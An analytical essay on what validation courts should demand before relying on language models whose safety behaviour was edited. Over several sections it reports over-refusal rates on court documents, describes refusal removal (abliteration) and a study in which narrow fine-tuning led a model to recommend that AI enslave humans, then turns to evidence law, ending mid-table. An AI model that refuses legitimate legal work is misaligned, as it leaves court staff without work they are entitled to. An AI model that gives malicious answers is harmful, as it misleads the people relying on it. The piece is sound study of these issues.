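# What validation a court should demand before relying on a safety-modified language model

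## Edited language models, forensic programs and the question a court faces

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. According to UNESCO's guidelines on AI in courts, cited in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026), 44% of judges have tried one. Some courts run their own. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court introduced an in-house assistant called ChatTF in 2025, according to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2026). The court has 40 judges and more than 170 clerks, and handles between 7,000 and 8,000 appeals a year. It can run openly published models on its own machines, so confidential files need not leave the building.

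These assistants have trouble with criminal cases. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports how three models responded when asked to summarise a passage from a public ruling on the sexual abuse of a child. Llama 3.3 refused, Gemma 4 provided a summary with a content warning, and Qwen3 provided one without a warning. A refusal is useless to a clerk who has to work on the ruling, and court staff may take a warning as an attempt to influence their view of the facts. Researchers use the term over-refusal when a model declines a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one.

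A simple remedy for refusals is to tell the model who is asking, but it works unreliably, and an institution cannot know in advance how its own model will respond. Kucherenko and colleagues gave four small models 1,652 paragraphs from the Swiss court's criminal judgments and asked for the key information, with and without an opening line in which the user claimed to be legal counsel at a national supreme court. With that line, Llama 3.1 refused 40.3% of the paragraphs instead of 19.0%, and in English 69.0% instead of 18.8%. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost none either way. Yet a one-sentence mention of the court halved refusals in the larger Llama model that Wuhrmann and colleagues tried.

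Someone may propose editing the model until it stops refusing requests. Anyone can check whether the refusals have stopped by repeating the requests. It is much harder to find out whether the edit also made the model slightly worse at translating, more likely to invent a date, or overconfident. A court asked to rely on the edited model needs evidence on those points.

### What an edit changes

A model's weights are the learned numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it outputs. The developer sets them by training the model on a very large body of text and then training it further to follow instructions. This further training includes safety training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can change them. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* counts thousands of "uncensored" versions of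 advanced models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Below, "the unmodified model" is the one the developer released, and "the modified model" is that model after someone changed its weights to alter its safety behaviour.

People edit a model's weights for several purposes. Fine-tuning continues the training on chosen examples, such as good summaries of judgments. Unlearning tries to remove the influence of some target, such as private records in the training text, while "preserving other capabilities" (Xu, Du and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Another survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods trade practicality, completeness and robustness against one another. Knowledge editing is narrower. It rewrites a single association, such as which country Rome is in. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) lists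 what a good edit must achieve: the new fact should hold however the user phrases the question, no other fact should change, the edit should touch few weights, and the model's overall quality should not drop.

Refusal removal, or abliteration, edits a model's weights so that it stops declining requests. It goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which reported that refusal in the chat models studied depended on one pattern in their internal activity. Suppressing that pattern made the models comply with requests they would otherwise have refused.

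All these edits can have side effects, because a model uses the same weights to answer questions on every subject. A change to its refusals or to a single fact can therefore affect unrelated answers. Research on knowledge editing has documented this best. In the experiments of *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), two established methods that rewrote thousands of facts at once substantially damaged the model's ability to reason mathematically, identify sentiment and judge what one sentence implies about another. The paper's own method kept nearly all of the original ability after 10,000 edits. *FisherEdit* (2026) likewise reports noticeable drops in coding and science scores from older methods and stable scores from its own. Both papers promote a new method, which gives their authors some reason to make the older ones look bad, but *KLOD* (2026) cites earlier work by other researchers who also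 found harm to reasoning and question answering. The amount of damage seems to depend heavily on the method and on how much it changes, so a court learns little from a general claim that model editing is safe or dangerous.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions all contained security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious or disturbing answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including a recommendation that AI enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The more important result for the Swiss proposal is that a control group of models, fine-tuned only to stop refusing, complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad change.

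That is only partly reassuring. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing is a different operation from refusal removal, and a model that doesn't talk about enslaving humanity may still be unfit to translate for a court. Edits can also cause smaller shifts. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) found that refusal removal altered two models' judgements on a task that neither had ever refused. Nobody can tell from an edit's purpose how far its effects reach, so someone has to specify which properties to measure and then measure them.

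### Accuracy, honesty and calibration

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct or, when the task is to translate or summarize a document, faithful to the source. For example, if a German ruling upholds a conviction for assault and overturns one for making threats, a French summary that swaps the two outcomes is inaccurate even if it reads well.

Honesty means not asserting what the model has reason to treat as false or unknown. Suppose a clerk supplies three pages of a judgment and asks when the complainant first spoke to the police, but the pages do not contain the date. The honest answer is that the pages do not give the date. A model that supplies a plausible date has failed, even if the date later turns out to be right, because nothing in front of it supported the answer. An answer can therefore be accurate without being honest, and a test that only marks answers right or wrong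 will reward a lucky guess.

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model attributes 200 unsigned messages to one of two suspects, each with 90% confidence. If about 180 attributions are correct, the model is well calibrated. If only 140 are correct, its accuracy is 70%, and a judge who trusts the stated 90% will give each attribution too much weight. A second model that also gets 140 right but states 70% confidence is no more accurate, but it is far safer to rely on.

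Removing a model's refusals could also affect its honesty. A court wants the model to stop refusing to summarise a ruling because it describes abuse, but it badly wants the model to keep abstaining when asked for a date that the pages do not contain. The two responses look alike on the surface. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared the internal patterns behind eleven types of refusal and found that the safety-related ones resembled each other more than they resembled refusals over a model's limits or unclear requests. It also found a core common to the different types, so an edit aimed at safety refusals could plausibly weaken abstention too. Each edited model therefore needs to be tested for this effect.

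### Four ways of relying on a model

How much testing is enough depends on what the output is for. In law, the proponent is the party or institution that wants the output relied on and must justify it. Who that is also depends on the use.

Sometimes a party offers the output itself as evidence. A prosecutor might submit a model's translation of the defendant's messages to prove what the defendant wrote. The translation then takes the place of a human interpreter's testimony, but the defence has no interpreter to cross-examine.

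More often, probably, an expert will use the model and then testify. For example, an analyst uses it to sort 50,000 messages, reads the ones it selects, and gives her own opinion in court. She can explain how she read those messages, but not why the model passed over the others. If the edit made the model more likely to skip some kinds of message, she will unknowingly base her opinion on a selection that underrepresents them. The rules of admissibility treat these two situations differently.

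A court may also use a model as its own aid, as the Swiss Federal Supreme Court does. *Open Source AI @ Swiss Federal Supreme Court*, a slide deck for a 2026 conference by Daniel Brunner, the court's head of IT, lists translation, summaries, spelling and search among the uses. His rules forbid drafting with the model, require training before access, and leave every decision to a member of the court's professional staff. He also distinguishes a summary that helps a colleague get an idea of a case from one that the court will publish. The main protection is that the clerks already know the languages involved and have the original in front of them. But a clerk who checks every line of a summary against the ruling saves no time, so this protection weakens as the tool becomes more useful. There is also no opposing party to object, and the parties may never learn that a model was involved, so the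 court that relies on the model is also the only one checking it.

Finally, a court may review a decision that an agency reached with a model's help. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Prüfung des Einsatzes Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Aufsichtstätigkeit* examines the AI systems that FINMA, the country's financial regulator, uses in supervision. FINMA oversees about 30,000 institutions and products with some 695 staff, so automated reading is attractive. If such a regulator used a modified model to summarise files, and a firm then challenged a sanction, the judges would see the agency's reasons and perhaps the summary. They would need to ask whether the agency had good grounds for trusting the model on files like the firm's when it made the decision.

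### Probabilistic genotyping as a comparison

Courts have faced a similar question before, with software that interprets DNA. A swab from a door handle or a weapon often carries tiny amounts of DNA from several people. The laboratory turns the sample into a chart of peaks, which are ambiguous because contributors may share some genetic variants, a variant that is present may not appear, and copying the DNA adds spurious peaks. Older methods made a yes-or-no decision about each possible genetic profile. Probabilistic genotyping software, such as STRmix or TrueAllele, weights each possible combination of profiles by how well it would explain the chart, then uses the weights to compare two hypotheses about who contributed.

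The result is a likelihood ratio, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, defines in its 2024 review of the field as

LR = Pr(E | H1, I) / Pr(E | H2, I)

Here E is the DNA evidence, H1 is the hypothesis that the suspect and, for example, one unknown person contributed to the sample, H2 is the hypothesis that two unknown people did, and I is the background information and assumptions. Suppose the software calculates that the evidence had a probability of 0.006 under H1 and 0.000002 under H2. The likelihood ratio is then 3,000, which means the evidence is 3,000 times more probable if the suspect and one unknown person contributed than if two unknown people did.

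The odds that the suspect contributed also depend on the odds before the DNA result. If the other evidence left the suspect no more likely a source than any of 30,000 other people, the prior odds were 1 to 30,000. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 3,000 gives odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. Treating the likelihood ratio as the odds that the suspect contributed is a common error known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

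The likelihood ratio also depends on the analyst's assumptions. NIST reproduces a textbook example in which one set of DNA data yields four different values. The ratio is 4,143 if the analyst assumes that the victim's DNA is in the mixture. Without that assumption it is 2,895, and a 1% correction for common ancestry in the population lowers that figure to 1,144. If the alternative source is the suspect's untested brother instead of a stranger, the ratio is 8. On a verbal scale that US laboratories use, the highest of these values counts as "moderate support" and the lowest as "limited support". NIST concludes that no sample has a single, true likelihood ratio.

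Much of this also applies to language models. Like forensic programs, they produce output through a computation that nobody in the courtroom can redo by hand, and choices that people made beforehand affect that output. Both can be tested on cases with known answers. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and check whether the software supports the right ones, and a court can give a model rulings whose correct summaries it already has. NIST warns that good average performance across many types of sample does not establish reliability in a particular case; establishing that requires results on samples of similar difficulty. This warning applies fully to modified models. For the Swiss court, a high score on English trivia would be little evidence that a model can summarize German rulings on abuse.

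The comparison fails first because the two kinds of software differ in purpose. Genotyping software answers one type of question about one type of data, so a laboratory can list what makes a sample hard (the number of contributors, the amount of DNA from each, its decay, the overlap between profiles) and prepare tests to cover the range. An assistant like ChatTF accepts whatever the clerk types. Brunner's slides cover both ChatTF and a narrow model that suggests which names to black out in judgments. He reports that the narrow model finds 92.26% of what it should and that 92.57% of its suggestions are right. Those two figures describe it fairly well, but no such pair could cover everything ChatTF might be asked to do. A general assistant therefore has to be validated for a stated use, in stated languages, on a stated sort of document.

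The comparison also fails over what an expert can inspect. People wrote the genotyping program line by line, so a hired expert with access to the source code can look for a line that departs from the published method. Because nobody wrote a model's weights, a defence team could have all the billions of them from before and after the edit, know exactly which had changed and by how much, and still not know whether the modified model will get a date wrong.

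The proponent of a modified model can use the unmodified model for comparison. Anyone can put the same thousand questions to both and see where the answers differ, much as a laboratory can run a new version of its software beside the old one. If nothing else in the set-up has changed, any differences beyond the chance variation between runs come from the edit. The comparison cannot reveal mistakes that both models make, so a test against known answers is still needed.

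## What the law of evidence already asks of machines

American courts have spent a century deciding when a jury may hear the results of a technique that neither judge nor jurors can check themselves. Their tests require the party offering the results to justify the technique, so a party that has changed a language model's weights has more to justify.

The oldest test comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 murder case. James Frye wanted the jury to hear that he had passed an early lie-detector test, which inferred deception from changes in blood pressure. A federal appeals court in Washington refused because the technique had not gained general acceptance in its field. Under *Frye*, a judge finds out what the relevant specialists think rather than assessing the science personally. Some states, including New York and Pennsylvania, still use this test. It can be demanding. In *State v. Pickett*,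 a New Jersey appeals court applying it gave the defence access to a DNA program's source code.

Federal courts left Frye behind in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court made the trial judge responsible for assessing reliability and listed five factors to consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has
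- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards control how people carry it out
- whether the field generally accepts it

No single factor is decisive, and a judge may consider others. In 1999 the Court extended the judge's duty to technical and experience-based expertise, so a proponent cannot avoid scrutiny by arguing that running a language model isn't science.

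Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets four conditions for expert testimony. Under part (a), the expert's knowledge must help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact. Part (b) requires sufficient facts or data, part (c) requires reliable principles and methods, and part (d) requires that the opinion reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since 2023, the rule has stated explicitly that the proponent must show each condition is more likely than not satisfied. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that the standard was made explicit because many courts had been treating the conditions as questions about how much weight the evidence deserved, when they determine whether the jury may hear it at all.

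The "more likely than not" standard describes how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable. A translation with a 51% chance of being right is not admissible on that basis. Because the proponent has the burden of proof, a gap in the evidence about an edit counts against the party relying on the edited model, and the defence does not have to prove that removing refusals damaged anything.

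### The five factors and an edited model

Suppose a prosecutor wants an expert to present a modified model's translation of the defendant's messages. Nobody has tested the modified model, so the prosecutor relies on the developer's test scores for the unmodified model, the published papers on it, and the experience of its many users.

That record covers only half of the testing factor. A language model can be tested, and the developer has shown how, but the developer tested a model with different weights. The old scores become useful once someone has measured how much the two models differ.

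The old record gives no error rate for the documents where the proponent needs one, because the model refused them and a refusal leaves no answer to mark right or wrong. When users did not say who they were, Llama 3.1 refused about 314 of the Swiss paragraphs that Kucherenko and colleagues gave it, and nobody could have measured its accuracy on those. Even if the prosecutor could prove that the edit left every earlier answer unchanged, there would still be no error rate for the documents that prompted the edit. To get one, someone has to run the modified model on that kind of material and mark the results.

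Peer review helps the prosecutor a little. Published research describes how refusal removal works and confirms that it stops refusals, but neither side disputes that. The research does not cover this particular copy of the model, and some of it, such as Fafuła's evidence of side effects, helps the defence.

Under the factor concerning standards, a court looks for routine procedures. A DNA laboratory has written procedures for running its software, and it records which version an analyst used. The developer of a language model may publish careful instructions for its own release, but those do not cover changes somebody else later made to the weights. The proponent would have to document who made the edit and how, and show that the tested file is the one that produced the translation. A copy from a model-sharing site may come with none of this documentation.

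The remaining factor is general acceptance. People download "uncensored" models for many reasons, so their popularity doesn't show that translators or forensic linguists consider them reliable. In a Frye state this factor is the central test, and the result could depend on how broadly the judge describes the technique. If the judge describes it as translation by a language model, the prosecutor can point to very wide use and treat the edit as a detail for cross-examination. Hardly any expert community exists whose acceptance a court could assess if the technique is instead defined as translation by a model after refusal removal. The narrower description seems right, since the parties disagree about the edit. Rule 702 makes the choice less important, because the proponent must show both that the method is reliable and that the expert applied it reliably.

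Rule 702 also covers the analyst who has a modified model select the messages she reads. Part (b) requires sufficient facts or data, and a skewed selection may not be sufficient even if she reads it well. She can address this by also reading a random sample of the messages the model did not select. Experts who don't prepare for questions about how they used a model take a risk. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert had used ChatGPT to help create his report.

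### Output without an expert

Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, but a party can offer a machine's output without one. A police officer could testify that she pasted the messages into a program and printed the translation, without knowing how the program works. The party could also replace her testimony with a written certificate under Rule 902(13), which covers records generated by an electronic process. The main obstacle is then authentication under Rule 901. One way to satisfy that rule is to describe the process and show that it "produces an accurate result". The standard is low because the judge need only find that a reasonable jury could accept that showing.

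Furman's committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the version released for public comment on August 15, 2025. The first of the draft rule's two sentences required "machine-generated evidence" to meet the requirements of Rule 702(a)-(d) if a party offered it without an expert and Rule 702 would have governed the same content coming from a witness. The second exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments".

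The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments before the comment period closed on February 16, 2026. On May 7 it rewrote the rule but decided not to publish the new version until technology experts had examined it.

The redraft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and lists the four conditions instead of referring to Rule 702. The new text ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The proponent must also give the other side reasonable notice.

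The committee's explanatory note is more useful here than the rule because it lists what a judge should look into: whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case, whether the training data suit the population involved, whether the system keeps the records needed to reproduce its output, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether the opponent has enough information about how it works. The note also warns about "function creep", the use of a system for purposes its makers did not intend.

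A modified model does better on some of these points than a commercial chatbot would. If the proponent started from openly published weights and hands over the edited file, the defence can run its own tests on the same model that produced the evidence. A company that offers a model only over the internet may have replaced it by the time of trial. But the modified model starts without any independent evaluation, because outside tests of the original were done before the edit.

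Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system works, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. This applies to language models, but an expert can still show reliability by describing how the model learned its task and then establishing a low error rate, for example with validation studies. For a modified model, the expert also has to describe the edit and establish the error rate with the edit in place.

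### The case against the rule

Much of the criticism was about the rule's breadth. The trial lawyers' group AAJ (2026) pointed out the "vast difference" between a Google Maps result and a mercury thermometer reading. The committee had listed the thermometer as a simple scientific instrument, even though no machine generates its reading. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, had replied that judges' good sense would confine the rule to machines that approximate human thinking, but AAJ was less confident. The new wording may not settle the argument, since it covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which could include a route planner because it recommends routes. A language model that translates evidence or picks out messages is close to a typical case under either definition.

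The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), but the committee answers that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert. Other critics thought the rule premature because they saw no problem yet. However, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because such output often functions like expert testimony. The Justice Department, whose prosecutors would often be the ones offering this evidence, cast the only vote against publishing the rule for comment, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*.

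Some critics shared the committee's aim but thought the text would defeat it. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A rule about evidence without an expert might look like permission to do without one, though the redraft's presumption in favour of an expert largely meets this objection. In written testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for its January 15 hearing, another critic objected to making judges translate the vocabulary of human experts into "the world of machines, models and algorithms". That is a fair complaint about drafting, but separate standards for machines would subject the same machine output to different tests depending on whether an expert presented it.

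Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, has proposed an alternative based on hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, largely because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. The proposal has some appeal because nobody can cross-examine a language model either. Furman's report, however, concludes that the hearsay rule probably does not apply to machines, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and a machine cannot be cross-examined. The federal rules also define a statement as something a person asserts. In practice, a general exclusion would keep out modified models' good translations along with their bad ones, and it would give nobody a reason to measure which were which.

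LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from a group concerned with civil litigation, raises the question of whether an opponent can meaningfully test admitted machine evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. The committee's note suggests that the opponent could call its own expert or show that the system has given contradictory outputs. The second option is quite practical with a language model, because the defence can run the same messages through the same weights several times and show the jury any translations that differ. The note also recommends that judges consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

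### Cost and delay

Contesting a tool can require an expert on each side and a separate hearing before the court reaches the facts of the case. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* lists the burden on litigators among the concerns holding up the federal rules. Edited models make this worse because each edit produces an untested model.

The work involved in testing is not hard to estimate. If a person who knows the languages needs ten minutes to mark one summary against the ruling it came from, marking 500 summaries from each of the two models would take about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks. That is far too much for a dispute over a small debt, but modest for a court as busy as the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, and the results stay useful until someone changes the model or the task. The amount of work is therefore a good reason not to require a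 full inquiry in every lawsuit, but a much weaker reason not to require whoever supplies a modified model to test each version once.

Who pays for the testing also matters. If the proponent doesn't test the model, the opponent, who did not choose the edit, has to. In a criminal case, the opponent may be a defendant with an appointed lawyer and little money for experts. A prosecutor who finds the testing too expensive can usually hire a human translator instead.

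### Where the rule stands

The committee met again in Boston on October 15, 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, which included speakers from OpenAI, Meta and NIST. Deepfakes raise the separate question of whether a recording is genuine, and the committee has a separate draft rule for them, Rule 901(c). There is little evidence that judges need such a rule. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, 15 had seen a party challenge an item as a deepfake.

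Rule 707 is still a draft, and its prospects have worsened. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360 later reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Ontario may adopt rules sooner. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the province's Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text of its rules in November. Meanwhile, a US federal judge who faces a modified model's output can apply Rules 702 and 901, and can borrow the questions in the committee's note to draft Rule 707 even though it hasn't been adopted.

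### When the court is the user

These rules govern evidence that parties offer, so they do not apply to a clerk who asks ChatTF for a summary, and nobody in the judge's chambers has a burden of proof. Yet an invented date in a summary may do more harm there than in open court, because it reaches the judge as a fact from outside the record.

Courts mostly govern their own use of AI through internal policies. In interim guidance issued in July 2025, the US federal judiciary cautions against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and has users check its output themselves. Guidance in England and Wales makes judges personally responsible for whatever is issued in their name. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the Council updated its advice on AI tools in October 2026. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI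 and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026) describes similar views from a panel of three judges at a litigation-software company's conference, where the discussion favoured practical limits in chambers over blanket bans and left final accountability with a human.

Policies of this kind regulate the person who reads the output. They rely on that person to notice mistakes, which gets harder as mistakes get rarer. A court with only such a policy could replace its unmodified model with a safety-modified one without any clerk breaking the policy.

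The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document it, allow for human oversight, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare the accuracy figures in the instructions. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts a general-purpose model to a high-risk use, becomes its provider and takes on these duties. A court in the EU that removed the refusals from an open model and used it on case files might therefore become the provider and have to produce the accuracy figures itself.

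The EU AI Act does not classify purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments, as high-risk, and it exempts some preparatory tasks. Summaries are a borderline case because a provider could call them preparatory, but a summary that shapes how a judge understands the facts comes close to the high-risk description. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. The Act does not directly bind the Swiss Federal Supreme Court because Switzerland is not an EU member.

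Different law applies when a court reviews an agency's decision. In the United States, a federal judge asks whether the agency examined the relevant data and gave a rational explanation for its decision. An agency that relied on a modified model's summaries would have to explain why it trusted them. The judge generally considers only the record the agency had when it decided, so he or she will usually disregard tests the agency runs after a firm has sued.

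## Inspecting the code and inspecting the weights

An opposing party who wants to know how ordinary software works will usually request its source code, the text that programmers write and a computer converts into a running program. In a Jersey City murder case, a court ruled in detail on when a defendant may have it. Later cases suggest that reading code reveals less than one might hope, and nobody can read a language model's weights the way a programmer reads code.

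### State v. Pickett

On the night of April 16, 2017, two police officers in an unmarked car saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara within a few blocks, and police found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. According to *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a decision of the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, conventional analysis identified Pickett as the main source of the DNA in two samples from the mask. The swabs from the guns did not meet the laboratory's criteria for that analysis, so the prosecution sent the data to Cybergenetics, the Pittsburgh company that makes TrueAllele. The program linked Pickett to the revolver and the mask but found no link to Ferrara.

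New Jersey's courts had not yet accepted TrueAllele, so the prosecution asked for a Frye hearing. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of the company that makes the program, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code and the records of its development and testing. Perlin objected that the code was a trade secret and that competitors could profit from it. He added that the defence did not need it, because the company had already supplied more than thirty validation studies and publications, and let outsiders test the program online.

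Cybergenetics offered an inspection, but on terms that made it nearly useless. The defence's expert could look at the code only while a company representative watched and a camera recorded. He could not run it, could take notes only by hand, and would automatically owe $1 million if he breached the agreement. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and Perlin himself estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. The company later dropped some of its conditions, but the two sides never agreed, and the trial judge denied the defence's request in June 2020.

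The appeals court reversed that decision on February 3, 2021. It accepted that the code was a trade secret but saw no need to choose between the company's secret and the defendant's rights, because a judge can issue a protective order, which gives the other side access and forbids it to pass the material on. To get one, a defendant must show a "particularized need", which means a need specific to the case. The judge considers:

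- whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including any expert testimony in favour
- how specific the request is
- how the court can protect the company's intellectual property
- any other relevant facts particular to the case

A defendant can fail this test. In 2020 the same court set aside an order to disclose the algorithms behind a ballistics imaging system because nothing concrete in the record supported it. Pickett's lawyers, by contrast, had a 24-page declaration from Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had already read the code of two other genotyping programs. They also named the records they wanted, including bug reports, change logs, every unexpected result in the validation studies, and the version of the software each study had tested.

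Upturn (2020), a technology-policy group, argued in a brief that software engineering can introduce fatal flaws even when the science is sound. It also pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used against Pickett was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. A proponent who offers the unmodified model's test scores to validate an edited model has the same problem, because those scores come from an earlier version.

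The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, was not persuaded by the 36 studies. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. None of the 36 examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Eighteen other courts had refused to order an independent review, but the judges thought that later courts had relied too heavily on one early Pennsylvania ruling, which had relied on Perlin's testimony. They left the details of the protective order to the trial judge, but noted that a model order for patent cases in Northern California contains no automatic fine and lets experts print parts of the code.

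The trial court issued its protective order on March 1, 2021, according to Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Source Code*, a list of rulings on the company's website. Schwartz recounts in *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae* that the state's highest court put the matter on hold three days later so that prosecutors could seek leave to appeal. They applied on March 22. The company's list runs to February 2026 but has no later entry for the case.

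Of the 24 cases on that list, only Pickett and one from Virginia show a disclosure order that no higher court reversed. The refusals did not always mean total secrecy. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* reports that the defence in a later case acknowledged that the company had previously let defence experts review its code. Much of the trade-secret dispute is therefore about the terms of access.

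The holding covers expert testimony based on "novel probabilistic genotyping software", so it would not bind a judge in a case about a language model. Schwartz complained that within a month defence lawyers were citing it to demand source code in a case about child sexual abuse images that involved no DNA. A judge could still borrow the reasoning, which depends on how much the evidence matters and how little the defence can otherwise find out.

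### What reading code has revealed

Vendors argue that the best evidence of a program's reliability is how it performs on samples with known answers, and that if it performs well, nobody needs to read the code. In a declaration, Cybergenetics counts more than forty validation studies of TrueAllele and says that none of them needed or used the source code. New Jersey prosecutors wrote in 2025 that the volume of such testing "truly speaks for itself".

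Two software engineers, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, answered this argument in a brief in Pickett. A program follows different paths through its code under different conditions, so it can be right on every sample in a study and wrong on the next one. If a fault affected one sample in 10,000, a study of 300 randomly chosen samples would miss it about 97% of the time. Someone who happened to read the relevant lines of code might find it within hours.

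*State v. Chun* (2008) is the best support for this argument. The New Jersey Supreme Court ordered the manufacturer, Draeger, to disclose the code of the Alcotest 7110, which the state's police used to measure alcohol on drivers' breath. Outside experts found significant errors, including a memory fault that could make the result wrong when a driver gave a third breath sample. The device normally takes two samples and requires a third only if the first two results differ too much, so routine tests would seldom have triggered the fault. The court accepted results from the version then in use, subject to conditions, and required a correction to the program in later versions.

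Heimdahl and Matthews also told the Pickett court that judges in Massachusetts and New Jersey had thrown out more than 30,000 breath tests in a single year. That figure is weaker evidence for code review than it sounds. Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, found that Heimdahl had described the New Jersey episode inaccurately. The problem was that a police sergeant had skipped a temperature check when calibrating the devices, which nobody could have discovered by reading the code.

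The record of STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, favours the vendors. The Pickett opinion cites errors in STRmix as a reason for code review, and STRmix (2021) published a reply two weeks later. According to the reply, code review had found none of the 14 faults identified in released versions of the software. Users or the company's own team found three by noticing odd results, and the other eleven were found by recalculating the intermediate steps separately. Independent experts had inspected the code three times and missed faults that were in it at the time. The company has an obvious interest in this account, but the Pickett judges conceded that testing had revealed the STRmix errors first. They put more weight on New York's Forensic Statistical Tool, where a code review exposed an undocumented step in the calculation.

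The Caneiro case is an example of a review under the Pickett ruling. Paul Caneiro was accused of killing four members of his family, and two laboratories had analysed DNA using different versions of STRmix. His lawyers included Tamar Lerer, who had argued Pickett's appeal. Adams spent three days with the older version's code in November 2022 but could not get the program to run, so he could not confirm that he had read the code used in the case. Judge Marc Lemieux blamed him for not asking the vendor for help. A second expert, Paul Martin, looked over both versions and thought they were professionally written, but noticed that the older one did not check for numbers too large for the memory set aside for them. He was not looking for bugs, and neither expert reported any.

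Lerer (2025), in *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, argued that neither tests on known samples nor a defendant's code review could replace verification by independent engineers, who check a program against detailed written requirements. Lerer had earlier won access to TrueAllele's code but now argued that access was not enough. Lemieux declined to require independent verification and admitted the evidence in March 2025. He also wrote that surviving a code review does not prove a program reliable, because it shows only that the reviewers found no proof that it was unreliable.

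On this record, testing should be the main evidence, and code review is most useful for showing which conditions to test. Once the experts in Chun knew about the fault with third samples, anyone could have confirmed it by giving three samples. Reading a language model's weights doesn't show an examiner which conditions to test, so the tests have to cover more of them.

### What an examiner of an edited model can use

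Another reason the Pickett court wanted the code was that a likelihood ratio, unlike a breath test result, which can be checked against a blood sample, has no true value to compare it with. The judges thought examining the calculation was the closest substitute. A competent reader can compare a translation or summary with the original and mark it right or wrong, so testing can establish more about a language model's translations than about a DNA program's likelihood ratios.

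Inspection establishes less about a language model than about a program like STRmix. Recalculation exposed most of the faults in STRmix because the published method specifies what each intermediate figure should be. That check has no real equivalent for a language model. An examiner could repeat the model's arithmetic, but agreement would show only that the computer had multiplied correctly, since no formula exists for the right summary of a judgment. The exception is the software that runs the model. People wrote that software, so an engineer can read it, or run the same weights with a second program and compare the results.

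The proponent of an edited model can still hand over a good deal. Each item in the table answers a different question.

| Item | What an examiner can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
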